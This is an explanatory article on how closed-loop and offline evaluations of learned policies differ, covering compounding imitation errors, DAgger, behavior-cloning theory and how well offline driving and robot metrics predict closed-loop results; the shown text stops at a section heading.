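# Closed-loop and offline evaluation of learned policies, and how to test systems that combine them

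## What separates closed-loop from offline evaluation?

Closed-loop and offline evaluation are two ways to measure how well a learned policy performs. A policy is a rule, usually a trained model, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Examples include the software that steers a driverless car, a recommender that picks the next video, and a language model that answers customers. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts during the test, and its actions determine the situations it meets next. In offline evaluation, the tester scores the policy from existing data, with no new interaction. The two methods often rank policies differently, largely because a policy's actions change the situations it later faces.

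### What a test is trying to estimate

The environment is everything that responds to the policy's actions, including people, tools and other vehicles. One run of the policy in its environment, from start to finish, is a rollout, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, written T. At decision t the policy faces a situation sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and a reward function r turns the pair into a number. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from recorded data, use the standard definition of a policy's expected return. For a policy π making T decisions it reads:

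J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],  t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

The E means an average over all the rollouts the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less; in a short task, one can set it to 1 and add up the rewards. The formula also covers language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the action in this case as mostly text, which the model chooses based on the whole history of the exchange because it cannot observe the full state of the world.

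For example, a home heating controller reads the room temperature every hour and switches the boiler on or off. Its environment is the house, the weather and the people who open the windows. One rollout is a winter week, so T = 168, and the controller earns one point for each hour in which the boiler setting suits the room. With γ = 1, J(π) is the average number of such hours per week.

The probability of any particular week is the probability of its starting temperature multiplied, for each hour, by the probability that the controller picks its action and the probability that the house moves to its next temperature as a result. Because the controller's choices affect this product at every step, the controller partly determines how often the room is warm or cold. The state distribution is how often each situation occurs, and J(π) averages rewards over the state distribution that π produces.

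An offline score averages a policy's performance over the situations another policy encountered, while a closed-loop score averages over the situations the policy itself helps create. Suppose a homeowner used to work the boiler by hand and kept a diary, which is now used to test a new controller. The owner is the logging policy, the one that acted while the data was collected, and the controller is the target policy, the one being evaluated. Suppose also that the owner kept the room warm in 95% of hours, and that the controller picks the right setting 99% of the time in a warm room but only half the time in a cold one. Averaged over the diary, the controller is right in about 97% of hours, which earns 162 points a week at one point per correct hour. When the controller runs the boiler itself, it sometimes leaves a cold room cold. If the room is then cold in 40% of hours, the controller is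 right in only about 79% of them and earns 133 points. Its accuracy in each kind of room and the scoring rule are unchanged, so the score drops only because cold hours now make up 40% of the average instead of 5%.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts this difference first among the structural reasons why the two kinds of score disagree for self-driving systems. It also points out that a recorded drive is one person's path through one traffic situation, so a score based on distance from that path penalizes other choices that may be just as safe.

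According to *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), scoring a robot against a fixed record of human behaviour assumes that the robot never strays from the recorded states and that the person's goals stay the same. Both assumptions fail once the robot is at work, because the person and the robot adapt to each other.

The record also lacks the consequences of actions nobody took. If the owner turned the boiler on at six, the diary doesn't show how cold the room would otherwise have become. Levine and colleagues call such "what if" questions counterfactual queries. Off-policy evaluation addresses them statistically by estimating the target policy's performance from data that a logging policy produced. It depends heavily on coverage, the extent to which the logs contain the situations and actions the target policy would produce. Coverage tends to get worse as a rollout goes on, because one error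 can lead to a situation where another is more likely.

### Four choices in every test

A tester makes four separate choices, and two tests that are both called "closed-loop" or both called "offline" can differ on any of them.

Offline evaluation takes every test situation from a log of demonstrations. In closed-loop evaluation, a list of starting tasks sets only the first situation in each run, and the policy's own actions help produce the rest.

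Evaluations also differ in what responds to the policy's actions. In a plain offline test, nothing does. In log replay, other people, vehicles or users repeat their recorded behavior regardless of what the policy does, so if the policy brakes earlier than the original driver, the car behind may drive into it. In a reactive simulator, other cars brake too, or a user simulator (a model that plays the user) reacts to the system under test. The return J(π) is always relative to some environment, so a rollout in a simulator measures the return in that simulator. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the environment in its symbol for the return, and its definition allows a trusted simulator to stand in for the real environment.

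A policy's score can come from comparison with a recorded human action, a program that checks the final state, a person, or another model. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of scoring method as separate from the choice of where to run the test. They note that a model judging a video cannot detect what the camera missed, such as excessive force or someone helping the robot from outside the frame. Even a fully interactive test can therefore pass a robot that failed if it uses such a judge.

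Lastly, the policy may keep learning during the test. A frozen policy has one J(π) to estimate, but if a policy updates its weights or stores memories between tasks, its score depends on the order of the tasks and on when the tester resets it. Gao and colleagues want testers to state what demonstrations, exploration, memory updates and weight updates they allowed, and to report adapted and unadapted results separately. This matters most for mixed systems, which are trained or tested on both fixed data and live interaction.

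The table applies these choices to the common types of test, two of which need defining. A preference log records which of two or more outputs people or models judged best. Prefix replay keeps the start of a recorded conversation or task fixed and has a new model produce the next step.

| Type of test | What supplies the situations | What responds to the actions | What scores the result | Learning during the test |
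|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | Recorded steps by a person or expert policy | Nothing | Match with the recorded action | Normally none |
| Preference logs | Recorded prompts and outputs | Nothing | Agreement with the recorded judgements | Normally none |
| Prefix replay | The recorded start of a conversation or task | Nothing after the new step | A person, program or model that judges the new step | Normally none |
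| Log replay | A recorded scene, with the policy's own movements added | Only the policy's own vehicle or body; everyone else repeats the record | Collisions, progress, rule violations | Normally none |
| Edited record | Recorded work, revised after each accepted action | A program that rewrites the remaining steps | Work saved or spoiled on the way to the recorded end state | Normally none |
| Reactive simulator | A starting state, then the rollout itself | Simulated people, tools or vehicles | Outcomes in the simulator, or a judge | Optional; the tester should state it |
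| Live use | Real users, roads or workplaces | The real environment | Real outcomes, sensors, people | Common in some deployed systems |

The edited record is the least familiar method in the table. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) uses it to test an assistant that suggests a user's next spreadsheet action. When the test accepts a suggestion, a program edits the rest of the recording. It drops steps the suggestion has already accomplished, inserts steps to undo the suggestion's mistakes, and checks that the revised sequence still ends in the same spreadsheet as the original recording. The assistant's actions therefore change what comes next, as they would in use. But the user's goal stays fixed, so the test counts a suggestion as a mistake even if it would have given a real user a better idea.

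### Fixed tasks, interactive tests and loose terms

An evaluation can use a fixed set of tasks and still be closed-loop. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) surveys 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for large language models between January 2022 and August 2026. Interactive tests appeared in 9.5% of the papers from January to August 2024 and in 28.2% of those from the same months of 2026, while the share with fixed collections of tasks or starting states barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.0%. In the 2026 group, 1,441 papers (25.1%) had both features, which is nearly nine in ten of the interactive ones. One of Wang's examples is Asuka-Bench, in which a coding agent builds a site for each of 50 fixed web-development tasks, receives feedback from a test in a browser, and revises its work. The feedback depends on what the agent has built, even though every agent starts from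 the same tasks.

These percentages are approximate. A language model assigned the labels from the full text of each paper, and Wang checked whether a sample of the papers belonged in the survey but did not check their labels on test design. An error in 5% of each year's labels could erase the small dip in fixed collections, but not the rise in interactive tests. The labels apply to whole papers, so a paper with both features may contain one fixed test and a separate interactive one.

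The terms are also confusing because researchers use them differently. In driving research, an open-loop test compares a planned path with the recorded one. Li and colleagues use "open-loop" for an agent that makes its whole plan from the first observation and carries it out without looking at the results, so the term describes the agent more than the test. Yu and colleagues, who write about models that predict how the world will change, use "open-loop" for tests in which the model predicts from a true recorded history, and "closed-loop" for tests in which a policy acts on histories the model has generated.

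"Offline" is also used inconsistently. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) use it for static test cases and call reactive simulations "online". A few paragraphs later they define the two terms as "during development" and "after deployment", which would make a simulator run before launch offline. Guan and colleagues classify path matching as "open-loop log replay", although no vehicle in such a test moves in response to the plan.

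In stricter usage, offline evaluation means scoring a policy from data already collected, with no new interaction, whether or not the system is in service. An open-loop score is an offline score of the action or plan a policy proposes in recorded situations, where the proposal can't change what happens next. Off-policy evaluation is therefore offline, but its result is not an open-loop score, because it estimates the return of a full rollout. A simulator run is closed-loop even if it takes place before launch. Log replay falls between open-loop and closed-loop, because the policy can change its own position but not the behaviour of other agents.

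### What each kind of test is good for

Recorded data is useful partly because live trials can be dangerous or time-consuming. Levine and colleagues write that letting a partly trained policy treat patients is out of the question, and that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained one, while the histories of past patients already exist. They are discussing training, but testing a policy on patients carries the same risk. Testing a conversational system is less dangerous, but every live trial takes up a person's time.

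Tests on recorded data are also repeatable. Two policies scored on the same log face identical situations, and a developer can rerun the test after every change. Live trials are much harder to repeat. Gao and colleagues note that somebody has to reset the robot's scene and score each attempt, and that conditions vary between sites and from day to day. Simulators restore much of the control, since a reset takes little effort and the tester can change one factor at a time.

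Realism is harder to rank because it covers both what the policy observes and how the world responds to its actions. A log from a real car contains real camera images, with all their glare and clutter, so its observations may be more faithful than any simulator's, but it lacks a realistic response to the policy's actions. A reactive simulator supplies a response, but only as good as its assumptions about physics and behaviour. Gao and colleagues single out wet and transparent surfaces as cases where those assumptions may fail. Only live use has both real observations and real responses. How much live use a tester can risk depends partly on the harm the policy could do. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't edit anything might go straight into its working environment, while one that changes many connected systems will probably need a sandbox.

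Gao and colleagues recommend screening candidate policies on logs, testing the remaining ones in closed-loop simulation, and reserving costly hardware trials for cases the earlier tests cannot settle. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the first screen keeping the right candidates. Guan and colleagues warn that a driving policy that strays from the recorded path but completes its routes may be the better planner. A screen based on distance from that path would reject such a policy before it reached closed-loop testing.

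## Why can small errors on recorded data become failures in use?

An offline score can show how often a policy errs in recorded situations, but not how long it takes to recover. Over a long run, recovery time can matter more than the error rate, so the policy with fewer errors on recorded data may be worse to deploy.

### Two policies over 50 steps

Suppose an expert completes a task without leaving the track, and a tester uses the recording to compare two policies. Policy A picks a wrong action in 2% of on-track situations and never returns once it is off track. Policy B picks a wrong action in 10% of on-track situations but always returns at the next step. Over 50 recorded situations, A makes one error on average and B makes five, so A scores better on the offline test.

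Now let each policy make 50 decisions of its own, starting on track. A is on track after decision t only if its first t decisions were all right, which has a probability of 0.98ᵗ. The expected share of the run that A spends on track is

(0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵⁰) / 50 ≈ 31.2 / 50 ≈ 62%.

For B, let pₜ be the probability that it is on track after decision t. If it was on track one step earlier, it stays there with probability 0.9. If it was off track, it returns for certain. So

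pₜ = 0.9 pₜ₋₁ + (1 − pₜ₋₁) = 1 − 0.1 pₜ₋₁.

Starting from p₀ = 1, the next values are 0.9, 0.91 and 0.909, after which they barely change, so B is on track about 91% of the time. Over 50 steps, A is off track for about 19 and B for about 4.6.

Which policy is better depends on the length of the run. A spends less time off track in runs of up to eight decisions, and B spends less in longer runs. Over 100 decisions, A is off track for about 57 steps, compared with nine for B.

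### Where the T² bound comes from

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, a developer fits a model to recorded pairs of situations and actions as if the pairs were independent. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the horizon.

Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. The bound then follows in three steps:

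1. Until its first departure, the policy does what the expert would do, so it meets the situations the expert would meet, and the recorded error rate applies.
2. The probability of at least one departure in T steps is at most the sum of the T separate probabilities, which is Tε.
3. After a departure, the policy may pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

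For policy A this gives 2,500 × 0.02 = 50 steps, the whole run, although A loses only about 19. The bound is loose because it treats every first error as if it came at the start. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a finer calculation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the policy then loses T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives A's 19 steps. While Tε is small, the sum is about half of T²ε, so it still grows quadratically. Going from 10 decisions to 20 raises A's expected time off track from 1.0 steps to 3.7. A long horizon also makes it harder to correct a recorded score statistically, since the usual correction multiplies together one weight per step.

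### How DAgger makes the growth linear

More demonstrations of perfect driving don't teach a policy how to get back on the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in situations the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
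2. That policy acts, and the developer records the situations it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take over some decisions at random, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with useless situations.
3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

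The aim is a low error rate ε′ in the situations the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Suppose the expert starts out making all T decisions in a run, and we hand them to the policy one at a time, from first to last. Each handover adds at most u times the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at that step, so all T handovers together add at most uTε′.

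This bound is linear in T only if u stays roughly constant as runs get longer, which requires the expert to be able to recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

The example fits the formula if an expert could always get back on track in one step, so that u = 1. B is on track 91% of the time, so it errs in about 9.1% of the situations it meets, and 1 × 50 × 0.091 gives the 4.6 lost steps found above. A errs in about 38% of the situations it meets, rather than 2%, which gives its 19 lost steps.

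DAgger's guarantee also requires that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to uT, that the training loss be strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum), and that some policy the model can represent fit the expert's labels well across all rounds. A small model might copy the expert on the track but lack the capacity to learn the recoveries too, and ε′ would then stay high.

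Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. Extra laps of human driving did not improve plain behavior cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger got 85.5% of characters correct and behavior cloning got 83.6%. In that task, the model's earlier guesses made up only a small part of its later input.

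### When a better algorithm can avoid T²

Rajaraman and colleagues studied a setting in which no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case. The task has S possible situations, the expert's rule may change from step to step, and the learner gets n demonstrations. The worst-case shortfall from the expert is at least about ST²/n for every algorithm, and behavior cloning achieves that rate when the expert is deterministic. Letting the learner query the expert during n runs of its own does not improve the worst case.

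The difficulty comes from situations that never appear in those runs, where the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. In the worst-case environment, a bad guess hurts performance for the rest of the run. DAgger's linear bound excludes such environments by assuming that recovering from a mistake adds little loss. Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the growth to T¹·⁵ or less when the expert is deterministic and the learner knows how the environment responds to every action.

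Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, got rid of the extra factor of T by changing the training loss. The older analysis counts wrong actions. The logarithmic loss, which is standard in language-model training, instead adds up −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the action the expert took. Minimizing the sum selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely. For a deterministic expert, the result satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

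J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest total reward possible in a run, Π is the set of policies the model can represent, and |Π| is its size. If a run either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the bound doesn't grow with the horizon. If every step can earn a point, R = T and the bound grows linearly.

The proof uses the probability that the policy and the expert would disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A guarantee on the expert's runs therefore applies equally to the policy's own runs. With the logarithmic loss, this probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are.

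With an error rate of 2% per step, policy A still has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps, and the consequences are the same as before. Foster and colleagues show how quickly that chance can fall with more demonstrations, while the T² bound describes how much a given error rate can reduce performance.

Their result also depends on three assumptions:

- **Shared parameters.** log|Π| must not grow with T, which is plausible when the same parameters serve every step, as in a language model. With separate parameters for each step, it grows in proportion to T, and the loss returns to T² when every step can earn a point. This matches Rajaraman and colleagues, whose expert may follow a different rule at each step.
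- **A deterministic expert.** If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a point, the learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations.
- **An expert the model can represent.** Π must contain the expert's policy.

In experiments, the loss did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

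The last assumption often fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proved that without it, any next-token training objective can do worse than the best available policy by a factor that grows at least linearly with T. One common cause is that the expert has better information than the learner. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues trained experts that knew a simulated robot's exact state, then trained image-based policies to copy them. As noise in the robot's motors increased, copying became less competitive with ordinary trial-and-error learning.

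Flawed demonstrations can also make the number of demonstrations needed grow with the number of steps in the task, T. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose good policy is replaced by a noisy one with probability η at each step. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, or 2% for a 50-step task, a learner with only recordings needs exponentially many demonstrations in T to match the good policy. If it can query the same noisy expert in the situations it reaches itself, the number is polynomial. This may help explain why interactive methods often do better in practice even though Foster and colleagues found no general advantage for them.

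### Why continuous actions can be worse

Steering angles and motor torques vary continuously, so a learned policy almost never reproduces them exactly. If every mismatch counted as an error, ε would be close to 1 and the T² bound would be useless. A useful bound must instead account for the size of the mismatch and whether it grows. A deviation that grows by 10% a step is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

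Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in systems that look easy to control. They assume that the expert is smooth and deterministic and that the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades quickly both under the expert's control and without any control. The learner is given only demonstrations, with no information about how the system responds to other actions. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, apart from random noise with a fixed distribution.

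The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system's expert keeps that system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the expert in the recorded states. Any policy that matches the expert there makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors in that system grow exponentially. If the system can be unstable without control, the same growth can defeat every method that learns from expert demonstrations alone. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behavior cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

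*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two remedies that robotics developers already use. In action chunking, the policy chooses a sequence of actions at once and carries them out without new observations. If the system is stable without control, disturbances fade during the sequence, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them by reacting badly. The second remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during data collection, so the recordings include slightly off-course states and the expert's corrections. This works even if the system is unstable without control, provided the expert keeps it stable. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't require the expert to label the learner's runs.

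Researchers still disagree about why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a policy gets the same reduction in worst-case error growth if it chooses one action at a time from an older state. This suggests that chunking helps because it uses past states, rather than because it commits to a sequence of actions. In both explanations, the policy reacts less to the latest state.

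Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values to avoid this problem introduces another error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the worst-case loss over T steps is on the order of T times the sum of the learning error and the rounding error, and more data reduces only the learning error.

A robot's controller settings can matter as much as its policy. Many policies output target positions, and a low-level controller then moves the joints toward them. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds the risk of failure using the product of the policy's offline loss and the controller's tendency to amplify errors. A stiff, lightly damped controller can therefore do worse than a softer one even if its policy has a lower offline loss.

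These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the expert, the learner and the environment:

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate ε on the expert's situations; cost of at most 1 per step | Up to T²ε |
| DAgger, from Ross and colleagues | Expert labels on the learner's situations; one error costs at most u | Up to uTε′, plus a constant |
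| Rajaraman and colleagues | Finite situations; a separate rule for each step; worst-case environment | T², even with expert queries |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss; shared parameters; a deterministic expert the model can represent | None if total reward has a fixed cap; linear if each step earns reward |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; unknown dynamics; expert data only; a simple, smooth policy | Exponential in the worst case |
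| Zhang and colleagues | Chunking in a system stable without control, or added noise in one the expert keeps stable | No exponential growth |

### Causes other than compounding

Offline and closed-loop scores can disagree even if no error leads to another. One reason is that several actions may be right. If an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, an exact copy of that expert will match the recorded choice in only half the cases, so its offline score will be too low. The offline score can also be too high, because a policy that averages the two routes may stay fairly close to both recordings and drive straight into the obstacle.

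A model may also copy a cue that is only correlated with the expert's action. If the owner in the earlier heating diary example changed the boiler setting 10 times in a 168-hour week, a controller that always repeats the previous setting would match the diary in 158 hours, or 94%. But if it controlled the boiler, it would never change the setting. More diaries of the same kind would not expose the problem, because repeating the last setting would score well on those too. In driving and robotics, a similar shortcut can produce a machine that never starts moving.

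Other agents also react to what a policy does. *Robots That Take Initiative* measures the effect with simulated household robots that predict which object a person will move next and move it first. Its data covers several weeks of routines in three simulated homes. The score is F1, which combines the share of the robot's moves that were useful with the share of the person's moves it anticipated. The table compares two existing methods under three conditions. In one, a scripted person keeps to the recorded routine and fetches objects the robot has misplaced. In another, a language model plays the person and can also accept, undo or redirect what the robot does.

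| Method | Offline | Scripted person | Language model as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

STREAK scores highest offline and with the scripted person, but almost zero once the person can object. In that test, undoing its actions took more moves than it saved, and the difference was 160% of the person's normal workload. The scripted person never objects, so the drop in that column must come from other changes. The robot alters its surroundings, and every five days the researchers retrain it on data that includes its own mistakes.

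Part of the gap comes from the test. A robot that knew all the person's future moves, but could act only one time step ahead, scored 0.651 with the scripted person and 0.617 with the language model, so even perfect foresight would not have reproduced STREAK's offline score. The language model also behaves more randomly than the script, and nobody has checked it against real users in this setting.

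*Robots That Take Initiative* also proves that drift can leave a robot making an error at every step. The proof assumes that each error permanently raises the robot's error rate by a fixed amount. If the rate starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points per error, there is a 95% probability that the robot will be making an error at every step by about step 303. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which rules out recovery, just as policy A does.

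A second proof concerns people who change their goals in response to the robot. Someone who normally has time only for scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns might make an omelet if a robot takes over the toast and hash browns. A robot optimized for the recorded breakfast won't know how to help with the omelet. The best policy for the recorded goals can't do better than the best policy for the goals people adopt once the robot is there, and it does worse if they switch to goals it serves poorly. If people's goals don't respond to the robot, this source of disagreement disappears. The experiment did not measure this effect because both simulated people kept the recorded goals.

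## How well do offline scores predict driving and robot performance?

To check an offline score, researchers evaluate the same policies on recorded data and in closed loop, then compare the two rankings, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A useful offline error measure has a ρ close to −1, because policies with less error should succeed more often. Some studies instead report Pearson's r, which has the same range but measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

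### Distance from the recorded path and rule-based scores

For years, the main open-loop score for a driving policy was the distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount the early evidence against this score. In the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs, the method that ranked first in open loop did poorly in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between distance error and closed-loop driving quality. Zhiqi Li and colleagues then matched the best distance scores on another set of recordings, nuScenes, with a small network whose only inputs were the car's speed and acceleration, so it had no information about the road.

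NAVSIM, released in 2024, still uses recorded scenes but scores plans by rules. The policy sees the real sensor data and plans the next four seconds. The benchmark then moves the car along that plan while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. The policy gets no new observations on the way, so this is still an open-loop score. For each scene, it is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

All five terms lie between 0 and 1. NC falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress compared with the most a safe plan could make. A safe, comfortable plan scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92, if it makes 80% of the possible progress, and 7/12, or about 0.58, if it makes none. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores 0 regardless of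 the other terms.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, where other vehicles react to the policy's car. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that does both but finishes its route gets a score of 42.

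Wang and colleagues gathered published results for 15 driving methods, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The NAVSIM score correlated with the Bench2Drive driving score at ρ = 0.90. For distance from the recorded path, they reported a correlation of ρ = −0.36 across seven methods, which is not statistically significant. The values they print give about −0.14, and the negative sign depends on one old method, TCP, which has by far the largest distance error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, ρ is +0.37, meaning that methods with larger distance errors tended to score higher on driving.

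Only three methods, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, appear in both comparisons, so the two correlations describe largely different sets of policies. Those three still support the conclusion, because NAVSIM ranks them in the same order as the closed-loop test, while distance error ranks them in reverse order.

The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only eight methods, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest methods, which rank last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, which a developer would most want to tell apart, ρ is only 0.60. The same model's score can also vary by about five points between Bench2Drive runs, and most of the published scores come from single runs. Eight methods are also too few to determine which parts of the formula matter. Multiplying NC, DAC and EP gives the same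 ρ of 0.90, and so does adding DAC and EP.

The largest reversal involves SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best collision, road-keeping and time-gap scores of the eight. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too cautiously and loses points in closed loop for being slow, but their data offer little support for this. The version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison excludes slow-driving penalties from the driving score and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also has a higher progress score (84.3) than Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), yet both beat it in closed loop. Over-caution may still matter in reactive traffic, where a hesitant car can get stuck, but these results don't establish that.

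### Why the gap grows with the length of the drive

A four-second plan can show whether a car is about to hit something, but not whether it will finish its route. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit with a platform that converts recorded scenes from several datasets into closed-loop simulations. It divides the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance into two parts.

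One part comes from changed observations, because a policy trained on real camera images may misread a simulator's rendered ones. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues kept the car on its recorded path and changed only the images. The planned paths then strayed much further from the expert's. Adding a second network that translates the policy's internal image features from one kind of image to the other removed most of the added error.

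The other part is a mismatched objective. Open-loop training and scoring assume the car will follow a plan to the end, but in use it carries out only the first part before replanning. Many driving policies propose several plans and use a learned scorer to choose one. Zhao and colleagues compared these choices with those a simulator would make using the true rule-based score. The gap in driving performance between the two methods widened once the simulation ran longer than the four-second plan.

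The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell as the simulations grew from 4 to 16 seconds. Only five policies contribute to the correlation, so its value at any one length is uncertain. This decline is expected if errors compound.

BridgeSim also reveals a reversal between two versions of one model. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, using an open-loop score as the reward, and it beats the original on NAVSIM. In BridgeSim it does worse in all three kinds of traffic:

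| Traffic in the simulation | DiffusionDrive | DiffusionDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the record | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Reacts to the car | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| Tries to cause accidents | 38.7 | 28.2 |

Training against an offline score can therefore make that score a worse predictor of driving performance. Some of the problem seems to come from how the model chooses between plans. Zhao and colleagues translated the image features as before, replaced the model's scorer, and had the car keep its previous plan unless a new one was better. These changes raised DiffusionDriveV2's score in reactive traffic from 31.9 to 54.0 without retraining the policy. But the new scorer uses nearly the same rules as the test and assumes an accurate map and good estimates of other vehicles' motion, so the gain may be smaller on a real road.

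### Giving more weight to likely failures

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average over every moment mainly measures how well a policy handles easy ones. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give more weight to moments when the policy is unsure. They run the network several times on the same input, with random parts of it switched off each time, and take the variance of its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty-weighted error is

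UWE = Σₖ βₖ · mean of [ uᵢ^γ · Lₖ(aᵢ, π(oᵢ)) ].

Here aᵢ is the recorded action at moment i, π(oᵢ) is the policy's action given its observation oᵢ, and uᵢ is the variance. Each Lₖ is an ordinary error, such as the absolute or squared difference, and βₖ is its weight. The exponent γ sets how much the variance matters. If γ is 1, a moment with four times the variance counts four times as much.

Aich and colleagues tested the metric on 82 variants of TransFuser, a driving model that combines camera images with laser scans, over 36 routes in CARLA. The metric had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier offline metric. NAVSIM's score did worse than the new metric in this test, although it predicted Bench2Drive results well across different methods. Using several separately trained networks to estimate uncertainty raised the new metric's correlation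 to 0.80 but took more computation.

The 0.69 may be too favourable. Aich and colleagues call the weights βₖ optimized but don't say which models they used to tune them. If they used the same 82 variants, the metric would fit those variants better than new ones. Some variants are also deliberately damaged copies of a network, which widens the range of quality and makes a correlation easier to find.

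The group also drove small robot cars in the real world. In short scenes with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every closed-loop measure. On longer outdoor routes, it predicted success best, but a plain average of the action errors predicted the driving score better.

Weighting moments differently can't add situations that the record lacks. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) add some of those situations before the test begins. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs so that a computer can render it from new viewpoints. For each recorded scene, they render views for positions, headings and speeds that the real car never had.

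The policy plans from each of these views, and the score gives most weight to the views closest to where it would probably have gone. If a policy tends to drift left, its score depends more on how it plans from views too far to the left, so the test can show whether it steers back. This doesn't require a simulator that responds step by step. Cao and colleagues found that the method explained 80% of the variance in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best existing open-loop method (correlations of about 0.89 and 0.84). Because the views are fixed in advance, the test can't follow a policy that drifts well beyond them.

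### A robot arm that never moves

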